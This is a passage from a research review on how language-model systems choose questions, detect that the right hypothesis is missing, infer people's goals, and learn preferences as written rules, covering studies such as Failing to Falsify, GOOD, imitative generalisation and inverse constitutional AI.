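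Developers can also train models to choose better questions, which would avoid the extra computation at each turn. Evidence is mixed on whether this training carries over to new tasks. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports that the training transferred to unseen domains and to a different information-gathering task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models on questions chosen by a Bayesian system and found no comparable transfer to a task left out of the training.

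### Choosing experiments in Zendo

In *Induction and Inquiry*, Piriyakulkij and colleagues used information gain to choose experiments in Zendo, the game where players work out a hidden rule about scenes of coloured blocks. A language model proposes several scenes to build, and the system picks the one with the highest expected gain. It calculates the gain over the distinct rules in its current pool, which it updates by sequential Monte Carlo after each result.

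The researchers tested whether this process resembles human learning. After seven experiments, people were better at judging scenes that broke the hidden rule than scenes that followed it. The system showed the same pattern, but a language model alone did not. The system also predicted people's judgments better than a Bayesian model built for these data. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much the choice of experiments contributed.

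The group's earlier study, *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, varied only that choice. The scores are out of 8, and guessing would give 4:

| How the system chose each experiment | Hard rules | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chose, given the current rules | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| At random | 5.84 | 5.03 |
| Highest information gain | 6.55 | 5.35 |

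The language model proposed worse experiments than a random generator did, although it could see the rules it was supposed to separate. With hard rules and only one proposal, the system scored 5.73 using the language model and 5.84 using the random generator. With ten proposals to choose from, it scored 6.55 using either one. The benefit came from comparing experiments, and the language model contributed mainly by proposing the rules.

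### The shopping assistant

The same approach works for questions in plain English. In *Induction and Inquiry*, a simulated shopping assistant asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. The hypotheses are the products, and a language model judges whether an answer is consistent with each product's description. Code would be of little use here, because few programs could decide whether a bottle of shampoo is "good for travelling".

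*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The experiment had 150 tasks, each with ten products of one type, such as phone cases or HDMI cables. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the customer. At each turn, the assistant wrote eight yes-or-no questions and asked the one with the highest expected gain.

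With three questions, the assistant found the right product more often than two other versions did with four. One version prompted GPT-4 to act as a seller, and the other prompted it to reason about what to ask next. The advantage had to shrink with more questions, because ten products contain only 3.3 bits of uncertainty. Three perfect yes-or-no questions can divide the products into eight groups, which gives an 80% chance of picking the right one, and a fourth can raise that to 100%.

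The task is easier in one important way than finding a person's rule, because the assistant has the complete list of products and the customer always wants one of them. The right answer is therefore always among the candidates. The experiment shows that choosing questions by information gain can find the right candidate quickly in this case, but it does not show what happens when the right candidate is missing.

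### Testing only what the current rule predicts

A learner that considers one rule at a time can't choose tests by comparing what different rules predict. Many people instead test cases that fit their current idea. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. Only 6 of the 29 got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 eventually found it.

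*Failing to Falsify* adapted this task for language models in April 2026. Each of the 80 test games starts with a triple that fits several rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the hidden rule, tests a triple and is told whether the triple fits. It succeeds if any of its guesses is correct.

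The researchers measured confirmation bias by comparing each test with the guess just before it. A test is compatible if the triple fits the model's current guess and incompatible if it doesn't. To check this, another language model translated each guess into Python, and software ran it on the triple. The measure is

I:C = (number of incompatible tests) / (number of compatible tests)

A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. Lower ratios indicate more confirmation bias. Wason's participants whose first announcement was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others.

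The study covered eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All eleven made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The researchers then tried two prompts based on interventions that had helped people:

- **Think in opposites.** The model picks a feature of the previous triple and tests a triple that is the opposite in that respect.
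- **Dual goal.** The model looks for two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples. DAX triples are those that fit the hidden rule, and MED triples are all the others. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

The table shows the six models that reasoned step by step:

| Model | Success, usual prompt | Success, opposites | Success, dual goal | I:C, usual prompt | I:C, opposites | I:C, dual goal |
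|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

For these models, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two interventions. For the five models without step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell to 13% with the dual goal.

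Higher ratios went with higher success in both groups of models, but confirmation bias was only part of the explanation. When Qwen3 32B reasoned step by step, its success rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The opposites prompt helped QwQ-32B while barely changing its ratio, so it must also have improved something else. Results also varied widely between kinds of rule. The dual goal raised Gemini's success on rules about positive and negative numbers from 40% to 93%, but lowered it on rules about odd and even numbers from 87% to 53%.

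The interventions also helped on tasks other than number triples. In the Blicket test, the opposites prompt raised average success from 52% to 62% for five reasoning models. The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B on its own tests from games played with that prompt. The trained model did better on number triples and the Blicket test without the prompt. It also became better at correcting wrong answers to competition maths problems, solving 60% of one set within six attempts, up from 33%. For the 32B model, the gains in maths were too small to distinguish from chance.

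The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a compatible test can disprove a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess, so choosing one isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose the guess is "powers of two" and the intended rule is "powers of two except 32". The only test that can expose the mistake is 32, which is compatible with the guess. An incompatible test such as 24 gets the expected "no" whether or not the guess is right. *Failing to Falsify* kept Wason's measure because its hidden rules were generally broad, so its results may not carry over to rules with exceptions.

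### When every candidate gives the same answer

Choosing questions by information gain avoids testing only a single favourite rule but, like KWIK learning, it treats a question as worthless when every candidate gives the same answer. If the pool contains "even numbers", "powers of two" and "numbers from 2 to 64", asking about 32 has an expected gain of zero. But if the person means "powers of two except 32", the answer would show that all three rules are wrong.

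Allowing for mistaken answers doesn't solve this. If there is a 1% chance of a mistake, the uncertainty about the answer is the same before and after learning which candidate is right:

EIG = 0.08 − 0.08 = 0 bits

A surprising answer would still move no weight from one candidate to another, because all three predicted it equally badly.

In the game about famous people, Choudhury and colleagues give "Was this person born in Antarctica?" a gain of about zero, since the answer is "no" for every candidate. This score is sensible if the candidates include the right person. They also warn that questions a model writes specifically to divide the current candidates can fit that sample too closely.

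Statisticians know this limit from designing physical experiments. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) notes that the standard Bayesian method assumes the statistical model is correct. When the model is wrong, information gain can favour experiments that look highly informative but aren't, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) therefore proposes using information gain alongside another measure, which favours experiments that would show if the model is wrong.

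Random tests offer a simpler safeguard because they don't depend on the pool. How well they work depends on how the missing rule differs from the candidates. Suppose the system has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 and has only "powers of two" left. Of the 96 untested numbers, that rule accepts two (4 and 32) and rejects 94. The table shows the chance that one more test would expose the mistake:

| Intended rule | Any untested number | A number that "powers of two" accepts | A number that "powers of two" rejects |
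|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two except 32 | 1% | 50% | 0% |
| Even numbers | 46% | 0% | 47% |

Random tests are good at finding a rule that is much broader than the current one, but when the current rule has only one exception, they rarely find it. Disconfirming tests, which use numbers that the current rule rejects, never find it. Testing numbers that the rule accepts finds it half the time, although this habit misled Wason's participants. A system that doesn't know whether the missing rule is broader or narrower needs to test both numbers that its current rule accepts and numbers that the rule rejects.

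Each of these tests uses up a question that could have helped separate the known candidates. In Zendo, purely random experiments led to lower scores than experiments chosen by information gain. Ranking random experiments by information gain wouldn't remove the blind spot, because any test on which all the candidates agree would still score zero. A system could instead use information gain for most questions and reserve a few for cases on which all its candidates agree. None of these studies measured how many to reserve.

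A rule that accepts few cases may need only a few extra questions. For example, "Do 4 and 32 both belong?" covers every untested number that "powers of two" accepts. A "no" would show that the rule is wrong, but the system would still need a new candidate.

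## Detecting that the intended rule is missing and adding new candidates

If the only candidate left is "powers of two", a correct "no" for 32 shows that the intended rule is missing, but 32 may never come up. A system can therefore detect the problem only when all its candidates fit badly, and it will miss the problem if even one wrong candidate fits well.

People can also succeed at a task without finding the rule behind it. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, analysed an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher had told them to match colours, which worked only for the red box. The true rule was to match the number on the key to the number of shapes on the box. 66% of the children opened all five boxes, but only 15% later applied the true rule to new boxes.

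### Signs that a rule is missing

The clearest sign that the intended rule is missing is that no candidate fits all the examples. But this can also happen because an example is wrong or because the model turned a correctly stated rule into faulty code, as GPT-4 sometimes did in Hypothesis Search.

Systems that allow for mistaken examples never eliminate every candidate rule, and an answer that is equally unlikely under all of them leaves the posteriors unchanged. However, the total weight before normalization drops, which is evidence that the intended rule may be missing. If the answer had a probability of 1% under every candidate, the total falls to a hundredth of its previous value.

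A low likelihood alone is weak evidence that the intended rule is missing. Even when the intended rule is "even numbers", four random examples have a tiny likelihood because there are so many even numbers to draw from. The system has to compare the likelihood with what it would expect if one of its candidates were right.

Surprising answers to new questions are better evidence that the intended rule is missing than a poor fit to the original examples, because the model wrote its rules to fit those examples. A single surprising answer may be a mistake, so the system can ask the question again. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and mistakes are independent, both answers should be wrong only once in 10,000 times. However, someone who misunderstood the question may give the same wrong answer twice.

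### A robot that discounts corrections it can't explain

Robotics researchers worked on this problem before language models wrote the hypotheses. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns from people how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses are different weightings of three features: how efficiently it moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far the cup stays from a laptop. Earlier methods estimated which weighting was right without checking whether any of them was.

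Their method assumes that a person tends to choose movements with a low cost:

P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the movement under θ)

Here θ is the weighting, and β measures how closely the person's movements follow it. The movements look random when β is 0 and almost perfect when it is very large. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer it along with θ and use it as a measure of confidence. If β is low for every weighting, none of them explains what the person did.

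Three demonstrations show how this works. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, so it could not represent the goal in the last row:

| Demonstration | Belief about the weighting | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated path that keeps the cup near the table | Strongly favours the right one | Highest |
| A person's imperfect attempt at the same goal | Favours the right one, less strongly | Fairly high |
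| Computer-generated path that keeps the cup away from the person | Spread almost evenly | Lowest |

People can also correct the robot by pushing it while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so the robot estimates β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push and u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. The constant k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people mind the effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. If the person pushes mostly sideways, they probably want something else.

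The robot then changes its weighting in proportion to how well it can explain the push:

new θ = old θ − α × P(explained) × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the change. The researchers estimated how β relates to P(explained) from trials in which they had told people what to correct.

In one example, a person pushed the robot so that it would keep a mug upright, but the robot only had a feature for distance from the table. With a fixed β, it wrongly changed the weight on that feature, and its movements began to oscillate. With an estimated β, it mostly ignored the pushes, so it avoided learning something false but still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

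Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, especially when its hypothesis space is rich enough to explain most inputs fairly well. The problem should be worse with English, which can describe almost any set of examples. Suppose a person means "even numbers without the digit 3" and says that 32 doesn't belong. A model that had settled on "powers of two" could change its rule to "powers of two except 32". The new rule fits all the answers so far, so there is no longer a mismatch to signal a problem, but it is still wrong about 6, 10 and many other numbers.

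### Testing all the candidates together

A statistical test can help distinguish a missing hypothesis from noise. In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed one for simulated systems that follow equations. Each system may include a mechanism that all the current candidates lack, such as an outside force or an effect that levels off.

Choosing experiments by information gain can miss such a mechanism, because an experiment on which all the candidates agree scores zero. Their method therefore looks for experiments that no single candidate could explain together. It then calculates

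E = (probability that a rival forecast gave the results) / (highest probability that any candidate gives them)

The rival forecast is fixed before each result, while the candidates' parameters are chosen afterwards to best fit all the results. This favours the candidates, so a high E is strong evidence against all of them. If one of the candidates is true, E reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs, however long the test continues. The full method uses stricter limits as it tests further sets of candidates, to control the overall rate of false alarms.

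Once the test rejects the candidates, the system revises them using a fixed list of possible changes. The table compares methods on 400 new systems, with at most 32 experiments each:

| Method | True mechanism found | Models fitted per system |
|---|---|---|
| Choose revisions and experiments together | 89.5% | 46 |
| Use the same test but choose them separately | 79.5% | 68 |
| Start with a much larger set of candidates | 77.0% | 422 |
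| Revise in response to prediction errors | 62.0% | 45 |

Revising in response to prediction errors also changed candidates unnecessarily in 6.8% of cases where the originals were adequate, compared with 1.9% for the full method.

In another 200 systems, the true mechanism wasn't on the list of possible changes. The method correctly reported that its list was inadequate in 88% of these cases and accepted a false model in 5.5%. These are good results, but the method needs candidates that give numerical probabilities. It also used an average of 18.7 experiments in the main test, and few people would answer that many questions to explain a simple task.

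### When the kind of rule changes

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) used a five-object version of the Blicket test to see whether a language-model agent could handle a kind of rule that its instructions don't mention. The instructions say that either any one blicket activates the machine or all the blickets are needed together. At first, for example, A and B are needed together. After a set number of successful activations, the rule changes without warning. In the easier version, C alone becomes enough, and in the harder one, C, D and E are needed together.

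The researchers compared three agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The **basic agent** had only the task description.
- The **structured agent** also had a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer.
- The **monitored agent** had the same plan and four monitors. Each monitor looked for a different sign that the plan was inadequate, such as a rule that had worked several times and then stopped working.

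A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each sign from 0 to 10. If a sign scored 6 or higher, the system could add a new stage to the plan and tell the agent about it. In the stage for a changed rule, the agent was instructed to test the objects again and find out what had triggered the change.

An agent can give the right answer by stopping before the change, so overall accuracy is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore also considered only the runs in which the agent activated the machine at least once under the new rule. The table shows the results for the harder version, with 50 runs per agent:

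| Agent | Right overall | Right after activating the machine under the new rule | Rule changed, but no activation under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70% | 73.3% (22 of 30) | 14% |
| Structured | 68% | 93.9% (31 of 33) | 28% |
| Monitored | 90% | 95.3% (41 of 43) | 6% |

The plan helped agents find the new rule, probably because it made them test combinations systematically. The basic agent named all five objects in all eight of its wrong answers in the middle column. The monitors made no significant difference to this measure. They mainly reduced the share of runs in the last column, where the agents always gave the wrong answer, usually the old pair.

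The last column may include agents that saw the old pair fail and gave up before finding the new rule, because the category is based on successful activations. That would explain how the monitor for failed rules helped. Alderete and colleagues describe the agents in this column as having stopped before they saw any evidence of the change, but then the monitor would have had no failure to respond to.

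Every time the monitored agent succeeded after a change, the rule-change monitor had responded first. The researchers call this response necessary for adapting, but that can only be true of the monitored agent, because the basic agent had no monitors and still found the harder new rule in 22 runs. In the easier version, the basic agent was right in 79 of the 81 runs where it activated the machine under the new rule. The language model could evidently consider that the rule had changed without being told this was possible.

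More exploration didn't always improve accuracy. In a test where the rule changed only after five activations, the basic agent was right in all 50 runs, mostly because it stopped before the change. The monitored agent explored more, triggered the change more often and was right in 84% of runs.

The monitors also failed to help with two other unexpected kinds of rule. When the right objects activated the machine only 70% of the time, the relevant monitor responded in 77% of runs, but the monitored agent scored 73.3%, compared with 76.7% for each of the other agents. In the new stage, the agent was instructed to repeat its tests but had no good method for weighing the results. When the order of the objects mattered, the monitored agent scored 30% and the basic agent 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

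The designers wrote all four monitors and the new stages in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a prepared extension can help if the agent adopts it when the evidence supports doing so, but not that an agent can invent a new kind of rule.

### Adding goals during a conversation

A person's goals are even harder to list in advance than the rules of a machine. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then say that the cake is for 12 people, and later mention that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls such situations open-universe assistance games. In an ordinary assistance game, a helper has to infer the person's goal from a fixed set of possible goals. In the open-universe version, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and the helper's reward is the number of current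 goals it satisfies.

GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) uses a language model to maintain several possible lists of goals in English. After each exchange, the model can propose new lists, remove implausible ones and rank the rest. An agent then acts on the likely lists or asks about the uncertain ones.

In one version, the model simply picks the most likely list. In the other, it compares lists in pairs. The winner gets two points for winning and the loser two for losing. If both are equally likely, each gets a win, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets a loss. The score of a list is

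(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

The agent acts on a list if its score is at least 0.85 and the uncertainty is low enough. Three clear wins and no losses give a score of 7/8, or 0.875, which meets the first condition. A list would get the same score by beating three poor alternatives, so a high score doesn't prove that the list is right.

To deal with this, GOOD always includes a placeholder for "other". The prompt tells the model to prefer the placeholder if the list it is compared with is unlikely.

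*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of GOOD that uses this "none of these" option more directly. A language model plays a person with each listed goal and a person with no stated goal, and the system calculates how likely each would be to say what the user just said. Suppose the listed goals are cocoa and noodles, and the user says, "I'd like something refreshing." If the person with no stated goal is the most likely to say this, the system asks the model for new goals. If that person is still the most likely to say it afterwards, the agent takes no action.

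The researchers checked whether this option would draw the system away from correct goals. They used 20 rephrased answers to multiple-choice questions as the possible goals. Adding the option lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 88.3% to 86.4% for one with 70 billion. The correct answer was always among the goals, so the test measures how much accuracy is lost when no goal is missing, but not how often the option detects a missing one.

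In the newer study, accuracy depended heavily on whether the right candidate was in the pool. On 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison always chose the right answer when the pool included rephrasings of all five choices. When a model had to generate ten candidates, with no guarantee that the right one was among them, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Answering directly without a list did about as well, at 36.7%.

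The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot, and coding (both writing new functions and fixing existing software). GPT-4o-mini simulated the users from written profiles such as "allergic to nuts", so no real person's preferences were involved. The two baselines used the same kind of agent without a list of goals. One received the whole conversation, and the other received only a summary.

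In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on task performance, as judged by a language model, at a slightly higher cost. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the researchers tried seven configurations of GOOD. They also had people rate some of the results from an older model, GPT-4.1-mini:

| Results and judge | Whole conversation, no goals | GOOD, pairwise comparison | GOOD, simple choice |
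|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery carts, people | 65.1% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| Grocery carts, language model | 76.2% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Robot actions, people | 43.8% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
| Robot actions, language model | 29.1% | 75.9% | 48.1% |

People preferred both versions of GOOD to the baseline. On the robot tasks, they saw little difference between the two versions, although the language model's evaluations showed a very large one. People did not rate the earlier version of GOOD significantly higher than an agent that used the whole conversation without listing goals. Neither study isolated the effect of adding missing goals, so the benefits may come partly from keeping the conversation organised.

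### Responding to an inadequate pool

The simplest response is to ask the language model for more candidates. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that does this after every experiment, showing the model how well each current equation fits and where its predictions are off. Because this doesn't depend on detecting a problem, the system can add the right candidate even while a wrong one still fits. However, it requires more calls to the model and produces more candidates to test.

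In *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), a learner works out the meanings of invented words by running tests. It gets new candidate meanings only when the results have ruled out every existing one. A language model then sees all the results so far and proposes up to five new rules. Each rule must fit those results and also pass four new tests, which are needed because the model wrote the rules to fit the old results. A wrong rule that agrees with the true one on half of all cases would still pass four random tests one time in sixteen.

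Asking again may also produce the same kinds of rules as before. When Qin and colleagues used language models to propose rules for the box task, the models mostly suggested simple matches by colour, shape or number. They never suggested more unusual rules, such as one that changes after ten attempts. Showing the model the answer that contradicted its rules may help more than drawing more samples.

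Allowing new kinds of rule can overcome this limit, but it makes the search larger. Ma, Gao and colleagues' results suggest that adding a few changes when the evidence shows they are needed works better than starting with a very large set of candidates. A person still has to supply the possible changes, or a model has to invent them.

A third response is to reserve some probability for "none of these" from the start. To update this probability, the system has to decide what an unknown rule would predict. The simplest choice is to treat each answer as a coin toss. The table shows what happens if "none of these" starts at 1%, every known candidate makes the same predictions, and each answer has a 1% chance of being a mistake:

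| Answers that fit the candidates | "None of these" after one surprise | After two surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 96% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 2.7% |

Each answer that fits the candidates roughly halves the odds of "none of these". After ten such answers, the system would treat even two unexpected answers as mistakes, although they might be real exceptions. A better option is to assume that the unknown rule resembles the current candidates. If it is expected to differ from them on one number in ten, the probability of "none of these" after ten expected answers and two unexpected ones is 28% instead of 2.7%.

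Qin and colleagues found that a model of the box task matched the children's behaviour best when it reserved probability for newly generated rules and allowed for keys that sometimes failed. But the new rules could assign a key to each box, and the model, like the children, often opened every box without finding the true rule. The result supports reserving probability as an account of how children learn, but does not show that it reliably finds the intended rule.

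The system can also ask the person for help. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should stop and ask when it has low confidence in every hypothesis. For a rule about numbers, an open question such as "Why doesn't 32 belong?" could supply an idea missing from the pool, while a yes-or-no question could only rule out candidates. Answering takes the person's time, and some people can't put their concept into words. None of these studies compared open questions with the other responses.

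Finally, the system can decline to answer. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, a learner without the language model could not represent the meanings of two difficult words. It left each word unresolved in all 30 runs rather than adopting a false meaning. Declining avoids errors but leaves the person without an answer, and it works only when the system detects that its candidates have failed.

Ignoring a correction is riskier than declining to act. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its original plan. This keeps the robot from learning a false preference, but the original plan may be what the person was trying to stop. If the robot is carrying hot coffee at an angle, it should stop even if it has no hypothesis about why the person pushed it.

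## Inferring people's preferences as rules, with people as judges

There is no answer key for what someone wants from an assistant, whereas ARC puzzles have official answers and the number game has a hidden program that decides which numbers belong. When a person chooses one reply over another, the choice is recorded but the reason usually isn't, and many reasons could explain it. A system can propose reasons in words and test them against the choices, but someone has to judge which reasons are plausible and what each one implies in a new case.

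### Letting people's sense of plausibility choose the rule

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building both kinds of judgment into machine learning and called the approach "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version using photos of dogs. The workers who label the photos know dogs but can't identify all the breeds. They have one set of labelled photos, D, in which every husky is on snow. They need labels for a second set, D′, in which some huskies are on grass.

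Two rules about huskies fit the training data D equally well. One says a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other says it is anything in a photo with many white pixels in the bottom half. A neural network trained on D may well learn the second rule and then misclassify huskies on grass. People find the first rule far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies.

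The method searches for a text z, containing instructions for labelling the photos, that maximises

log P(z) + Σ over (x, y) in D of log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, regardless of the labels, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts z would label photo x as y. The sum is the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, as in Ellis's system, but here people supply both.

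Suppose that D has 100 photos of huskies, and that either rule would lead people to give each correct label a probability of 0.95. The priors here are invented:

| Instruction | Prior | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 0.01 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| A husky is a photo with a white bottom half | 0.00001 | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |

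The photos don't distinguish between the two rules, so the prior determines which is more probable. Three more photos would be enough to outweigh the prior if the white-pixel rule gave their labels a probability of 0.95 and the other rule gave them only 0.05.

People can't judge every possible text, so the method trains models to imitate them:

1. People compare texts by how plausible they are, and compare labels by how well they follow from a given text. Two models learn to predict these judgments.
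2. The system searches for the text with the highest total, z*. When the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the models learn from the new judgments.
3. People read z* and use it to label a sample of photos from D′.
4. A final model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of D′.

The final model only has to handle photos like the ones it was trained on, because people generalise from snow to grass, where a network might fail. Its labels should therefore match people's on average, although it could still make rare mistakes that never appeared in the sample.

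Barnes uses dog breeds only as an illustration, since the workers could use a breed guide. The main concern is supervising models that have learned more than people know. People can train a model only on questions they can answer, and the model may learn to answer as a person would even when it could give a better answer. If z contained what the model had learned from its data, people could use z to work out answers they could not otherwise check.

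Human judgment, like Ellis's tuned prior, can favour the wrong rule. If a photographer marks pictures for a winter catalogue and they all happen to show huskies on snow, people may find the rule "pictures of huskies" more natural than "pictures with snow", but the photographer probably meant the second.

### Texts that are too long to read or judge

Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. One problem is how to search for a good text. Training software can calculate which small changes to a network's weights will reduce the error, but it can't do this for a string of words. Barnes suggests having people write candidate texts and training a model to imitate them. Language models can now propose the candidates instead.

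Another problem is that writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text, and some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes hopes that AI assistants could find the relevant passages for people, or that two AI systems could debate what the text implies while a person judges.

A different reply is to make z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, for example that a certain neuron detects dog ears. People could then run the network instead of following instructions about individual pixels. But wrong notes can fit the data too. If someone labelled the network's snow detector as a husky detector, the network would still give the same answers on D. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the "husky detector" takes no input from the parts that detect ears, tails or fur. So the notes are useful only if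 people can understand the network well enough to check them.

In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving expects that z would in practice be a network that produces statements when asked. The formula still needs a single prior for everything the network might state. Irving's example starts with four statements that all describe a husky as a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog in slightly different words. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is also about 90%, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding the unrelated statement "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 90%, lowers this to about 81%.

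A system that multiplied all five probabilities would get 59%, and with 100 versions of the husky statement it would get about 0.003%. Merging statements that mean the same thing would help, but it isn't clear when to stop merging, because a network can change a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes in many small steps that each barely alter the meaning.

People usually deal with this by thinking about a few statements at a time. Irving considers whether the prior for the whole of z could be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of statements. That can't always work. Suppose two coins are tossed, and take the statements "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match". Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the third statement is "the coins differ" instead, any two are both true with probability 1/4, but all three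 can never be true. Someone who judged only pairs could not tell these two sets apart, even though the second is contradictory.

In an exchange included in Irving's notes, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, suggested that ordinary debate might be enough. Two AI systems that disagree about the probability of a long text could divide it in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a single sentence. Irving replied that this seems to assume that pairs of statements are enough, because people judge only one or two statements at the end. Shah pointed out that a person can't immediately judge the last sentence in light of all the others. He thought further debate could settle it, but Irving did not know what such a debate would look like. Shah also warned that a capable system could exploit any case in which such an assumption fails. Irving thought an assumption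 that holds only approximately might still be safe with a large enough margin for error, but was not sure the method would work.

A system may also contradict itself across separate conversations without anyone noticing. In an example Irving takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, a system could recommend both economic stimulus, which makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage, which makes sense only if it doesn't. Evan Hubinger, who published the notes, suggests letting each debater point out how its opponent would have answered a different question.

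Finally, people may understand a text differently from the system that wrote it. Irving suggests that people should be able to ask what a word such as "fluffy" means. The formula also gives some protection, because people who misread a text will choose wrong labels on D, which lowers the text's score. But it doesn't penalize misreadings that don't affect the labels on D. For example, two people could agree about every dog on snow and still disagree about a wolf-like mongrel on grass.

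### Principles from pairs of answers

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to summarise such choices as a short list of written principles. In constitutional AI, a model gives feedback based on principles that people have written, while the inverse method starts from the feedback and looks for the principles. GOOD also infers what people want, but from conversation instead of choices.

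The aim is to find the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(people's choices, choices that model M makes when given c)

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two choices match. Unlike Barnes's formula, this one has no term for how plausible people find the principles. A language model also applies them, so they don't have to work in human hands.

The system builds the list in five steps:

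1. A language model sees two answers and which one the person preferred, and proposes several principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It uses two different prompts by default to get a wider range.
2. The system groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to all the pairs, deciding whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
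5. The system drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that don't help to predict the choices. It ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

The testing matters a great deal. When Findeis and colleagues left out steps 4 and 5, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

The researchers first used artificial data, where they knew the right principles. Each dataset had 30 pairs, ten for each of three principles. In one, the principles were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The lists that the system produced were often close to the originals. This was an easy case, because they had made each pair to illustrate a single principle.

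### How many choices the principles reproduce

The next test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers judged by people. When simply asked to pick the better answer, GPT-4o matched most of the people's choices, and giving it the principles lowered the match rate slightly. A model with preferences like people's can therefore reproduce their choices without using the principles.

Findeis and colleagues dealt with this by reversing every choice, so that the system had to find principles that GPT-4o would normally reject. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices on pairs that the system had not used to write the principles:

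| Pairs used to find the principles | Without principles | With principles | Opposite of the choices without principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 66% | 73% |
| 324 | 34% | 61% | 66% |

The principles clearly moved GPT-4o's choices in the right direction. But reversing its normal choices would have worked better, as the last column (100% minus the first result) shows. The single instruction "choose the worse answer" might have summarized these data better than the list of principles did.

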